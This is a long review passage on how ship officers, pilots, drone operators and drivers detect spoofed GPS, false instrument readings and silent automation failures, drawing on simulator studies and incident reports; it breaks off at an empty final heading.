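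A deck officer can do something similar with a depth alarm. If the alarm is set to slightly less than the shallowest depth expected on the planned route, the echo sounder can check the ship's position without anyone having to remember to look at it. The alarm on the *Royal Majesty* was still set to zero.

Computer-based control rooms do not seem to change operators' monitoring strategies much. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* reports about 88 hours of observation of 11 operators in a newer plant. The operators used strategies similar to those in the older control rooms but often carried them out differently. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, which draws on the same observations, adds that operators regulated their own workload and needed to know more about the interface. With fused data, they would need to know where to find the separate sensor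 readings and which values the software has calculated from others.

These studies are good evidence of what skilled operators do, but they do not measure how many hidden faults operators catch this way. Findings from one setting may also not apply to another, since a ship's bridge on a clear night may be much quieter than a nuclear control room.

### From a discrepancy to a judgment

Noticing a discrepancy is only the start. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, describe the rest with a model that Stefano Grazioli developed to explain how people detect deception on the internet. It has four steps:

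1. Activation: a reading contradicts what the person expects.
2. Hypothesis generation: the person thinks of possible explanations.
3. Hypothesis evaluation: the person tests each explanation against some criterion.
4. Global assessment: the person combines the explanations that survive and decides whether the information is deceptive.

Gontar and colleagues give the example of a landing approach. The instrument landing system guides aircraft down a radio beam, usually at about 3 degrees, but its antenna can produce false beams. Pilots can guard against these by comparing their vertical speed with their forward speed. At 140 knots over the ground, a 3-degree descent requires about 740 feet a minute, while a false beam at 9 degrees would require about 2,250.

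A pilot who sees the higher figure might suspect a faulty instrument, a false beam or an attack, and can check the aircraft's height against its distance from the runway. Five nautical miles out, an aircraft on the correct path should be about 1,600 feet above the runway, while one on the 9-degree beam would be at about 4,800. This check would show that the path is wrong, but not whether somebody had interfered with the signal.

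Gontar and colleagues consider hypothesis generation the key step, since a pilot who never thinks of an attack cannot recognize one. Grazioli's own experiment suggests that the next step, evaluating the hypothesis, matters more. In *Where did they go wrong?* (2004), he had 80 business students visit either a real commercial website or a copy with six deceptive changes, such as forged praise from authoritative sources. Prompting students to consider deception helped only weakly. Competence at evaluating that possibility strongly distinguished the students who detected the deception from those who did not.

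Experts can lack this competence too. In *Detecting deception*, Johnson and colleagues (2001) asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four companies. The partners did not know that all four had committed fraud. Many missed the manipulation, but a few consistently detected it. The researchers attribute their success to rules of thumb learned from experience, which is hard to acquire because auditors rarely encounter fraud.

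Gontar and colleagues could still be right about cockpits. Internet shoppers already know about fraud, whereas a pilot may never have considered that an instrument reading could come from an attack. But a pilot who is warned only that an attack is possible still has to test whether one is happening, which is harder.

Ordinary faults are often easier to test because their consequences are familiar. A hydraulic leak produces a low-pressure alert and then perhaps a low-fluid alert, and the crew has a checklist for it. During an attack, pilots may not know which readings to trust, whether a checklist applies or what will happen next. Pilots in Gontar and colleagues' simulator reported a heavier workload during attacks.

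In two small nuclear studies, crews went through these steps or stopped partway. The NRC describes one at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where two crews dealt with simulated accidents while some indications were missing or wrong. They detected the bad indications in most scenarios. Typically, someone pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew, and they compared it with other indicators. Sometimes they tested it by taking an action with a known effect, such as opening a valve, and checking whether the reading changed as expected.

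When the crews missed a bad indication, they were concentrating on the details of a procedure or on parts of the accident that did not involve that indication. Even the faults they detected confused them at first and took extra time to identify. Operators also trusted the displays less when readings were wrong than when readings were missing.

The other study, *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019), presented a two-person crew with accidents in which some indicators falsely showed normal conditions. The operators noticed inconsistencies and joked that one of them "could be a cyber-attack", but they did not pursue the idea. They explained that their job was to follow procedures and stabilize the plant, and that diagnosis came later.

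The reactor core had enough cooling in every scenario, partly because automatic safety systems also acted. A crew can therefore stay safe without completing the diagnosis if it has a procedure that works whatever the cause. A ship's crew near a shoal has fewer such options, because the safe direction to turn depends on the ship's position. The two studies covered three crews in total, which is enough to show how crews can detect a fault but too few to estimate how often they do.

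### Why people explain discrepancies away

A single cue is weak evidence of a hidden fault, as the earlier calculation about a missing buoy showed, so operators are usually right to dismiss it. Another example with invented numbers shows how to weigh several cues, including cues that share a source and checks that find nothing wrong. Suppose one watch in 1,000 has a hidden fault, and a cue such as an unexpected depth appears on 90% of watches with a fault and 5% of those without one.

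Out of 100,000 watches, 100 have a fault, and the cue appears on 90 of those 100. It also appears on 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy watches. An officer who sees the cue therefore has about a 1.8% chance (90 in 5,085) of facing a real fault.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes it easy to add more cues:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (0.90 / 0.05)

Each independent cue multiplies the odds of a fault by 18. A check that finds nothing wrong multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11.

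| Evidence | Chance of a hidden fault |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One cue | 1.8% |
| Two independent cues | 24% |
| Three independent cues | 85% |
| Two cues from the same receiver | 1.8% |
| One cue, then an independent check that finds nothing wrong | 0.2% |

An officer who dismisses a single cue will be right 98 times in 100. But an officer who sees three cues over an evening, and judges and dismisses each before the next appears, will estimate the risk at 1.8% every time, when the risk given all three is 85%. This may partly explain why the Halden crews did well when someone told the whole crew about a suspect reading, since the others could then add what they had seen.

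A second cue from the same receiver adds no information, whether it is worrying or reassuring. An officer who notices an odd depth may check a second chart display on the same feed, find that it agrees with the first and feel relieved. The risk is still 1.8%, but anyone who mistakes the second display for an independent check will estimate it at 0.2%.

The probability of a fault before any cue appears matters as much as the cues. In an area of known interference, where perhaps one watch in ten has false positions, a single cue raises the chance of a fault to 67%.

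### Checking drones by camera

Researchers at Duke University made the best direct measurements of people checking a position against an independent reference, using a simulator they built for supervising several drones. A map shows each drone's reported position, which may be false, while the drone's camera shows its actual position.

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 34 each completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. They had to keep the drones out of hazard areas and count road intersections in the camera images. Over the two sessions, each participant faced eight GPS spoofing attacks, in which a drone turned between 30 and 60 degrees off its course. A drone that turned 45 degrees would be about 765 m from its planned position after flying another 1 km.

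A notification appeared 10 to 20 seconds after every attack, and seven more notifications were false alarms. After a notification, the participant could compare the camera view with the map immediately or first steer the drone towards a place with more distinctive features. If the view and the map did not match, the right response was to take control of the drone and send it home.

Without formal training in detecting attacks, participants correctly judged 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. They got at least 80% of their decisions right in 47 of the 72 sessions. Supervising six drones instead of three did not significantly reduce their accuracy, although the drones suffered about three times as much damage from hazards. People who played more video games did better, but only two participants played daily.

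Every attack triggered a notification, so the experiment measured how well people check after a prompt. It did not test how many would have noticed a straying drone unprompted while counting intersections through another drone's camera. The notifications also gave operators much of their reason for suspicion, since more than half signalled real attacks. An operator starting from a risk of 1 in 1,000 would need more than two independent cues of the strength in the example above to have equal reason to suspect an attack.

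The results would look worse if real attacks were rare. If only one notification in 100 came from a real attack and people judged as they did in the experiment, then in 10,000 notifications they would correctly identify 78 of the 100 attacks but also send home about 1,580 healthy drones. Fewer than one in 20 of their "hacked" verdicts would be right. Operators would probably become more sceptical, which would reduce the false verdicts but also cause them to miss more attacks.

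The longer participants spent on detection, the smaller their share of correct decisions tended to be. The correlation was −0.375, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. The researchers suggest guiding operators towards earlier detection. But difficult comparisons probably take longer and produce more errors, so making people decide faster might not help.

Elfar and colleagues analysed 641 attempts to check a drone's location. Participants compared road patterns in 59% of attempts, with an error rate of 15%. They used changes in terrain, such as coastlines, in 24% (error rate about 20%) and landmarks in 17% (about 19%). These differences in error rate are small enough that they could be due to chance. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (2019), Zhu, Cummings and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to infer unobserved stages of the task from the sequence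 of operators' actions. They identified two dominant strategies, which did not differ significantly in accuracy.

Where and when operators check the camera may matter more than their strategy. Elfar and colleagues trained software to predict, from roads, terrain and landmarks, whether a person would confuse two locations. Their system uses these predictions to plan routes and tell the operator when to check the camera, while limiting the extra workload. This help would be most useful against an attacker who diverts the drone slowly. The attacks in the experiment turned the drone sharply, but a slow deviation keeps its real position close to the displayed one for longer, so the camera view may match the map well enough that the operator doesn't notice the attack.

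## What happens when pilots and navigators receive false position signals?

In simulators, most pilots who received false navigation data noticed that something was wrong, often within a minute or when the runway came into view. They were worse at finding the cause, and many stopped using the affected equipment altogether. GPS interference affects hundreds of real flights a day, and false position data also affects clocks, terrain warnings and some inertial units. Crews sometimes learn that they are off course only when a controller tells them. Repeated false alarms have also created a risk that crews will ignore a real terrain warning.

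### Student pilots with false flight data

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots at a university in Florida. Each student made three short flights in a simulated Cessna 172, a single-engine light aircraft, while scripts falsified values on the main flight display. On a flight to Fort Myers, false distances and courses led towards a different airport. On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, they led towards the parallel runway, and the displayed speed was too high. After take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed dropped to 60 knots and then to zero.

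The students took an average of 47 seconds to respond. The average was 52 seconds for the seven beginners, 47 for the 14 students with a private licence, and 42 for the nine with a commercial licence or an instructor rating. At 110 knots, an aircraft flies about 1.6 nautical miles in 52 seconds and 1.3 in 42.

The researchers concluded that experience significantly shortened response time, but their statistical test does not support this. Their result (F = 221.90) is what comparing the three average times with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 that label the experience levels produces, and it would be large even if all three groups had responded equally fast. A valid test would compare the differences between groups with the variation among students in the same group. Experience may well have helped, but with groups this small, a ten-second difference could also be due to chance.

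Students who responded faster did not necessarily find the cause. All the students seem to have blamed a failed radio or navigation instrument at first. More experienced students were more likely to radio for help when unsure. The researchers also classed fewer of their flights as failures or as dangerous, for example because the student slowed almost to a stall.

On two of the three flights, blaming an instrument was more sensible than the scoring suggests. The researchers falsified the indicated airspeed, which a real Cessna 172 measures from air pressure, not GPS. Spoofing would change the displayed ground speed. A student who sees the airspeed fall to zero in normal flight has good reason to suspect the airspeed indicator, but the researchers counted that belief as a failure when the wrong procedure followed.

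The simulator also had a moving map that the scripts could not falsify. Students flying to Fort Myers could discover the deviation by comparing the map with the main display, whereas real spoofing would often make both wrong. However, the students had no alarms or air traffic controller to help them. The study is therefore better evidence of how students reason about contradictory instruments than of how often pilots would catch real spoofing.

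### When a warning helps

Gontar and colleagues varied both the attack and the warning, so their experiment can separate the two effects. They had 21 pilots fly an approach to Munich by hand, once with a warning and once without. For ten of the pilots, a falsified radio beacon made a needle on the display swing round as if the aircraft had just passed over the beacon, eight nautical miles too early. The correct response was to keep going and turn 3.8 miles from the beacon, as the chart required.

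A controller warned the pilot that the aircraft might be under cyber-attack and then ruled out further radio contact. The warning was false for the 11 pilots whose beacon worked normally.

| Situation | Pilots who turned at the right place | Average workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 11 of 11 | 24 |
| No attack, false warning | 8 of 11 | 37 |
| Attack, no warning | 4 of 10 | 49 |
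| Attack, true warning | 7 of 10 | 42 |

An attack without a warning also drew the pilots' attention away from flying. In the 25 seconds after it began, they spent 35% of their viewing time on the speed, altitude and attitude indicators, compared with 60% for pilots who had neither an attack nor a warning. A false warning lowered the share similarly, to 39%. Average trust in the aircraft's systems was 4.0 on a seven-point scale after an attack without a warning and 5.5 after a normal flight. A single false warning did not noticeably reduce trust.

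The warning seems to have helped pilots who were under attack and misled some who were not. Of the 21 pilots, 15 turned correctly with a warning and 15 did so without one. The differences within each group are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the warning would improve decisions only if almost half of all warnings were true. As in the drone experiments at Duke University, a prompt's value depends on how often it is right.

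Despite random assignment, the pilots under attack averaged about 6,060 flight hours and the others about 950. This difference probably doesn't explain the main result, because the more experienced group made more mistakes. Each pilot in the attack group also encountered the same false needle swing twice, so some may have learned from the first. The attack falsified the signal from a ground beacon, not GPS, and the sudden swing it caused was much easier to see than a slow drift in position.

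### How pilots discover a false landing path

Pilots have a strong independent reference once they can see the runway. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) asked 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 to fly simulated flights on which an attacker interfered with a radio system. On one flight, a false landing beam led to a point about 2 km too far along the runway. An aircraft that followed it stayed 107 m too high all the way down, while its instruments showed a normal approach and no alarm sounded.

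All the pilots noticed before landing. Four corrected their path by eye and landed. The other 26 abandoned the approach and began to climb at an average height of 930 feet, soon after they came out of the cloud. At the usual rate of descent, they were about 80 seconds from touchdown. Many said that everything had seemed fine until they could see the lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is too high or too low.

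Nine of the 26 pilots chose a GPS-based approach for their next attempt. This worked in the simulator, but an attacker who can falsify a landing beam may also be able to falsify GPS. Some pilots pointed out that a beam ending short of the runway would be much more dangerous, because the approach could look normal until very late.

*Investigation of the Impact of an Undetected Instrument Landing System Failure* (2025) studied errors in this more dangerous direction. Its experiment was modelled on Alitalia Flight 404, which crashed near Zurich in 1990 after a landing-system receiver failed without a warning, killing 46 people. Six pilots flew four approaches by hand in a simulated DC-9. On the last approach, the needles stayed centred even when the aircraft drifted below the correct path or to one side of it. The briefing had not mentioned possible failures.

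Five pilots abandoned the approach, and the sixth corrected the path by eye and landed. One pilot noticed almost at once that the instrument was not working properly, probably because the needles never moved even though the pilot was constantly making small corrections. At least four, including the one who landed, reacted only after leaving the cloud. One of them, an airline captain with about 7,000 flight hours, saw that the runway lights did not match the needles.

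The researchers conclude that flying by hand helped the pilots notice the failure. That is plausible, but nobody in the experiment used an autopilot, so there was no comparison. They also found that experienced pilots noticed sooner, although only the captain had more than 170 hours in aeroplanes. They call the study exploratory. Its clearest result is that pilots can reject a convincing but false reading when they have a good view of the runway, but an aircraft in cloud may hit the ground before its pilots get that view.

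Pilots can find some errors earlier by checking their height against the approach chart. In a simulator study for Europe's aviation regulator, published in 2018, researchers altered the aircraft's navigation database so that the descent path reached the ground about half a nautical mile before the runway. The cloud base was only 300 feet. Five of six crews found the error by comparing their altitude with the chart. The sixth skipped this check, continued to the minimum height and climbed away because the runway was not in sight.

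The same trials included a false loading report, which six of seven crews accepted, setting the aircraft's trim in the wrong direction for take-off. Some pilots said they would have questioned such a large change on a real flight, but they also had no quick, routine way to check the loading report, as they had with the chart for the descent.

### A ship that turned while its track stayed straight

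An attacker who knows where a vehicle is can steer it without making the display look wrong. In June 2013, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas did this to the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, as it crossed the Mediterranean. According to Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*, the team began with faint copies of the real GPS signals and strengthened the copies until the receiver followed them. The team then made small changes to the false position.

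Such an attack makes the ship's own course corrections take it off its planned track. If the false position moves slightly to the left of the track, the autopilot or helmsman steers right. The chart then shows the ship returning to the track, when it has actually moved to the right of it. The attacker can repeat this as often as necessary. The yacht ended up on a course parallel to its planned track but hundreds of metres away, and no alarm sounded. Humphreys said everyone aboard could feel the turn, but "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight line".

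The course change needed for this can be very small. At 12 knots, a ship three degrees off course moves sideways about 19 m a minute and is 500 m off its track after 26 minutes. The compass would show the three-degree change, but officers often steer a few degrees to one side to allow for wind or current. A radar distance to a landmark on either side of the ship would show the error much more clearly.

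The team's equipment was on the yacht's upper deck, although Humphreys said the attack would also have worked from miles away. The demonstration showed that a chart display can hide a real turn, but it did not test how often officers who are cross-checking their position would notice the turn.

### How false positions spread through an aircraft

Most spoofing that aircraft encounter in service is much cruder. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup, which brought together 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and other specialists in 2024, found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civil aircraft. The usual targets are drones and missiles in or near war zones, and airliners happen to receive the same signals. The false position may be far from the true one, and the clock may jump by hours or years. Crews can still miss the problem at first because several systems react to it in different ways.

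The flight management system, which calculates the aircraft's position and guides it along the route, may go wrong first. Many such systems choose the source with the best reported accuracy, and a spoofed GPS receiver can report excellent accuracy. The system may then reject correct signals from radio beacons because the beacons seem too far from the false position, just as bad data can exclude good data in voting.

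The false data also affect systems that pilots may not associate with GPS. A wrong time in the aircraft's clock can disrupt text messages between pilots and controllers, since some ground systems reject messages whose timestamps seem too old or in the future. Hybrid inertial units can incorporate the false position into their own estimates. The terrain warning system may compare a false altitude with its map of the ground and sound a "pull up" alarm at cruising height. A crew may therefore see a radio fault, a navigation fault and a terrain warning with the same cause.

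A receiver can also seem to recover and then fail again hours later. Each satellite broadcasts data about its own orbit, which the receiver stores until they expire. A spoofer can send false orbit data for satellites that are still below the horizon, with a time stamp several hours ahead. When the aircraft leaves the spoofer's range, the receiver uses genuine signals from the satellites above it, and the position looks right. When the other satellites rise later, the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits in its memory, and the position becomes wrong far from any spoofer.

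The workgroup thinks this may have happened on a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft was spoofed early in the flight, and its broadcast position then kept jumping around during the journey to the United States. Even if a crew checks its GPS just after leaving a spoofing area and finds the position correct, the GPS may be unreliable later.

Controllers often see the effects before pilots do. Controllers in the workgroup regularly saw aircraft follow the wrong path after leaving airports in Cyprus, Israel and Lebanon, sometimes towards restricted areas, and the crews were often unaware of it. Radar gave the controllers an independent reference that the pilots did not have. Staff at one control centre filed 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing in the first seven months of 2024, and in 382 of them the aircraft could not navigate and needed headings from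 a controller.

Pilots can miss the error even with a clear view of the ground. Several crews told the workgroup that they had almost landed on the wrong parallel runway in good visibility because a shifted map had led them towards it. In the landing experiments, the view had contradicted the instruments, but these crews saw a real runway roughly where they expected one, so the view seemed to confirm the map.

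These reports don't give a detection rate, because they leave out any deviation that neither the crew nor a controller noticed. The workgroup also surveyed nearly 2,000 people, almost all of them pilots, and about 70% were very or extremely concerned about the effect of spoofing on safety. Respondents chose to take part, and three-quarters had experienced spoofing, so they are probably more concerned than pilots in general.

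### How common is interference?

The workgroup counted 41,000 spoofed flights in the month to 15 August 2024, or about 1,300 a day. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, a CNN article (Hunt, 2026), reports that GPS interference affected around 900 flights a day in the spring of 2026. Both figures come at least partly from the tracking company SkAI Data Services, but they may not measure the same thing, so they do not prove that the problem has shrunk.

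GPS interference may be growing in Finland. The transport agency received 1,704 reports of it in 2025, or fewer than five a day, and 421 in the first two months of 2026, or about seven a day. These counts are an uncertain measure because they depend on crews' willingness to file reports. Some pilots told the workgroup that they had stopped reporting spoofing because they saw it all the time.

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) analysed the positions broadcast by more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025, looking for places where many ships seemed to make impossible movements at the same time. It found persistent anomalies in 31 areas, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22 of them.

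This method is well suited to detecting crude spoofing over a large area, but it would probably miss an attack like the one on the yacht, which affects a single ship and produces a smooth, believable track. The statistics are therefore likely to leave out the errors that are hardest for a crew to notice.

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, lists the grounding among accidents attributed to spoofing in *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), but cites no finding by accident investigators. The ship-tracking study did find spoofing in the Red Sea, but its data end about three months before the grounding. Spoofing is a plausible cause, but neither source establishes what the ship's receiver showed, what the officers checked or whether an alarm sounded. Without those details, it is unclear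 whether this was a hidden fault or one that the crew knew about and could not manage.

### When the crew knows that GPS has failed

The crew of an air ambulance noticed that it had lost GPS before the aircraft crashed in New Mexico on 14 May 2026, killing all four people aboard. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the FAA had published a notice to warn pilots. The aircraft, a twin-engine Beech C90, had left Roswell for the mountain town of Ruidoso shortly before midnight. *NTSB: GPS Jamming Active Before C90 Accident* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, about eight minutes after take-off, the crew told a controller it had lost GPS and needed a heading.

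The controller gave the crew headings and asked for the jamming to stop. The crews of three other aircraft also reported losing GPS. The crew had planned a GPS approach but asked to use the airport's landing beam instead. At about 12:08 a.m., some 31 miles from the airport, the crew reported seeing Ruidoso and offered to continue by eye. Controllers then let the military resume jamming, according to ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026). The aircraft descended to about 9,400 feet, climbed again and struck a mountainside at about 9,950 feet.

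The NTSB's preliminary report does not give a cause, and the final report is due in 2027. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told ABC News that losing GPS should not lead to the loss of an aircraft, and asked why a crew that could see the runway would fly into a mountain. One possible answer is that a town's lights can be visible at night when an unlit mountain is not, but nobody has established that this happened here.

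The crew may also have had fewer alternatives than it seems. Ryan notes that the airport's automatic weather station was out of service. Both published instrument approaches to the runway required a local air-pressure setting for the altimeter, so neither was authorized without one. The crew needed another safe way to reach the airport or a reason to turn back, and they would have learned nothing new about GPS from a better alarm.

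On 25 December 2024, the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight near Grozny in Russia also knew that they had lost GPS. According to Hunt, fog made it hard to land using radio beacons, and the crew turned back after two attempts. The aircraft then lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Putin later said that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Two navigation specialists told Hunt that it would probably have landed safely at Grozny if GPS had been working. If they are right, the interference kept the aircraft in a dangerous place without damaging it directly.

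### When pilots stop believing terrain warnings

Pilots who have learned that a system can be deceived may later reject its correct warnings. In another of Smith and colleagues' simulated flights, a false "terrain, pull up" alarm sounded about 500 feet above the ground, just before landing. Twenty of the 30 pilots obeyed it and climbed away, and ten landed. When the 20 made a second approach, the alarm sounded again. Eleven switched the system off, eight landed despite the alarm, and one climbed away. That pilot switched the system off on the third approach.

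One false alarm was therefore enough to change the response of 19 of the 20 pilots who had obeyed it. Their choice was reasonable because the weather was good, the ground was fairly flat, and most were sure where they were. But none of the 12 who switched the system off would have trusted it later in the flight, when a real warning might have mattered.

The pilots were slower to stop relying on the collision-avoidance system, which issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. An attacker generated up to ten imaginary aircraft during the flight. Pilots followed an average of four or five false instructions before they switched the system to showing traffic only, and 11 of the 30 eventually turned it off. Several had noticed that the imaginary aircraft behaved oddly, but procedure requires pilots to obey the system's instructions within seconds.

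After each of the three attacks, at least a third of the pilots stopped using the affected system. For the landing beam, this meant choosing another kind of approach. The figures may overstate how quickly an ordinary crew would stop using a system, because these pilots knew the study was about cyber-attacks. They also flew without a second pilot, who might have argued for keeping a system on or been the first to suggest switching it off.

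In service, the false terrain warnings come mostly from spoofed GPS data. The workgroup reported in 2024 that false warnings had become so common that crews distrusted warnings and reacted late. Some alarms continued from cruising altitude until landing, and crews could not silence them. An airline pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes switch off terrain warnings for this reason. The FAA cautioned in 2026 that trust in such systems can be hard to regain.

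The danger is greater because terrain systems produce two kinds of warning that can sound alike. The enhanced, look-ahead warning compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map, and false GPS data can set it off. The basic warning uses a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, and GPS spoofing does not affect it. A pilot who has heard "pull up" many times over flat desert may hesitate when the radio altimeter triggers the same words near a mountain. The workgroup describes this as a risk and does not cite an accident in which it happened.

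A warning can be worth obeying even if it is almost certainly false. Smith and colleagues estimate that breaking off an approach and flying another costs a Boeing 737 about $216 in fuel. Suppose that ignoring a true warning would cause a crash costing $200 million. Climbing away is then cheaper if more than about one warning in 900,000 is true. If the response costs $100,000, perhaps because the aircraft diverts to another airport, the threshold rises to one in 2,000. The crash figure is invented, but any realistic value would favour obeying warnings near the ground.

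A terrain warning at a cruising height of 35,000 feet must be false, because no mountain on Earth is that high. Obeying it can be dangerous, since a steep climb in thin air can bring the aircraft close to a stall or into the path of another aircraft. Some crews told the workgroup that their speed had fallen rapidly after they responded to such a warning. Warnings are hardest to judge during a descent through cloud after spoofing, when they could be true and the crew is no longer sure where the aircraft is.

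## Do drivers notice when a car's perception is wrong?

When a car begins to steer off the road, drivers in simulators usually react within a second or two. They react less reliably when the car fails to respond to something ahead, because it gives no sign of the failure until it should have braked. In one test-track study, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. Drivers have a better independent reference than most pilots or ships' officers because they can see the road, but they may have only two or three seconds to use it. Fog and low sun can impair the driver's view and the car's cameras at the same time. The US road safety regulator is investigating whether Tesla's software detects that loss of visibility and warns drivers in time.

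### How a neural network combines cameras, radar and lidar

The fusion methods in earlier sections follow formulas that an engineer can read. Many cars instead use a neural network, software with millions of numbers that engineers set by training the network on recorded drives with labelled vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings.

In a common design, separate parts of the network process the camera images, the radar echoes and the lidar points. Each part converts its data into a grid of the ground around the car, seen from above. This is hardest for the cameras, because a single image does not measure distance directly. The network then stacks the grids so each square holds information from every sensor, and further layers combine that information. The output is a list of possible objects, each with a position, a size and a score. The system sends objects with a score above a threshold to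 the software that plans the car's path, and discards the rest.

A very simplified model shows how an object can disappear at this last step. Suppose the score for "vehicle ahead" is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + r − 3))

where c is 4 if the camera image shows a vehicle and 0 if it does not, and r is 1 if there is a radar echo and 0 if there is none. The radar counts for less because it also picks up echoes from signs and bridges. With a threshold of 50%, a stopped car has these scores:

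| Situation | c | r | Score | What the planning software receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, clear weather | 4 | 1 | 88% | A vehicle |
| Stopped car, camera blinded by glare | 0 | 1 | 12% | Nothing |
| Empty road under a metal sign, clear weather | 0 | 1 | 12% | Nothing |

The last two rows are identical because the model treats a blinded camera the same as a camera showing an empty road. A real network can learn to distinguish these cases only if its training included enough glare or if separate software estimates how well the camera is working.

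Training can also make a network depend too much on one sensor. If the cameras and lidar always worked in the training data, the network was never trained to work without either. Engineers can reduce this problem by blanking out a sensor at random during training, but the network is still limited by what the remaining sensors can measure.

A missed object may also leave no residual. Tracking software needs a predicted position to calculate a residual, so it can do this only for a vehicle that the network has already detected. If the network then loses the vehicle, the tracker typically keeps the predicted position for a short time and then deletes it, just as it would if the vehicle had turned off the road.

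Some systems detect objects separately with each sensor and combine the results afterwards, so the software can record that the radar detected an object where the camera did not. In a network that combines the data earlier, that disagreement is spread across thousands of internal numbers that a driver cannot interpret and an engineer can barely interpret without special analysis.

### The driver can see the road but not the car's plan

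A driver can see a stopped lorry without any of those internal numbers, but can't easily tell whether the car has detected it too. The car may behave exactly the same way in either case until it brakes or fails to brake.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 100 km/h. To stop comfortably, at 3 m/s², it has to start braking about 129 m away. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² takes about 48 m. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has the 80 m in between, or 2.9 seconds, to realize that it won't, move a foot to the pedal and press hard. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the driver can hesitate for only 1.4 seconds.

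The driver could avoid this by braking before the car normally would, but doing so at every obstacle would make the automation pointless. Experienced users seem to compromise by intervening early in situations they distrust. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. They described switching the automation off because they expected it to fail, it behaved oddly or the weather was bad. In a keyword count, actual or expected failure came up 138 times and bad weather or poor visibility 75 times.

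These interviews are useful evidence of how drivers anticipate failures, but not of how often they succeed. Nordhoff recruited mainly through online communities for Tesla owners, and 30% of the participants were engineers.

Drivers anticipate perception errors best when they know which situations are difficult for the car. Heavy fog is an obvious one, but sun glare that affects a camera behind the windscreen may be less obvious to a driver wearing sunglasses or using the visor.

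### When the car steers wrongly

Researchers call a failure that triggers no alert a silent failure. Of these, drivers can probably notice steering errors most easily, because the view through the windscreen starts to change unexpectedly.

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), people supervised an automated car in a simulator on a bend with a radius of 80 m. In each 15-second trial, the software added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, so the car gradually drifted towards one edge of the road. A car could drift like this on a real road if it followed the wrong marking. The errors ranged from negligible to urgent, and participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. In some trials they also had to listen for target letters in a stream of speech.

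The researchers measured how much time remained, when the driver took over, before the car would cross the edge of the road. If a fault would take the car off the road in 4.7 seconds and the driver takes over after 1.5, 3.2 seconds remain. When the error was milder, drivers responded later and their response times varied more. The listening task also affected response times.

Participants took over before the end of 85.6% of the analysed trials. Some of the remaining trials contained errors so mild that the trial ended before the car was in any danger, so the remainder is not a miss rate. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since every trial contained an error and lasted only 15 seconds. Even so, the researchers' statistical model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures on real roads.

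How often drivers respond too late depends on how much their response times vary, as well as on the average. Suppose drivers must respond within 3.5 seconds and take 2 seconds on average. If their response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, about one response in 740 is too late. With a standard deviation of 1 second, about one in 15 is too late, but a carmaker that measured only the average could not distinguish the two cases.

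A visual task makes a failure harder to notice because the driver may not be looking at the road when the car starts to drift. Louw, Kuo, Romano and colleagues (2019) studied this in a simulator in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns after silent automation failures* ("NDRTs" are tasks unrelated to driving). According to Mole and colleagues' summary, drivers doing an extra task reacted more slowly and left their lane more often. They also reacted more slowly and less consistently on straight roads than on bends, where a failure was more urgent.

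Drivers who notice a problem quickly may still respond too late. In the simulator experiment described in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the automation reached its limits in a bend, and all 32 drivers crossed into the oncoming lane. Their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, partly because they had to put their hands back on the wheel.

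Simple geometry suggests why even an attentive driver can fail in such a case. If a car doing 80 km/h stops steering in a bend with a radius of 200 m, it moves sideways relative to the lane by about 1.2 t² metres after t seconds. If it starts 0.8 m from the lane marking, it crosses the marking after 0.8 seconds. It is 1.7 m off its path after 1.18 seconds and 3.7 m off after 1.74 seconds. The speed and radius are invented, but no realistic amount of vigilance would keep the car in its lane in a bend like this. This limit matters for the controllability ratings in ISO 26262, which depend on what drivers can be expected to manage.

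The same experiment included a false detection, in which the emergency braking system braked for no reason. Every driver could feel the braking, but 25 of the 32 could not override it by pressing the accelerator. Half of the participants had received information like that in a real car's manual, and at least nine of these 16 must have failed, since only seven people succeeded. Drivers may know that the car is wrong but not know how to stop the braking, or not press the accelerator hard enough.

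### When the car misses a hazard

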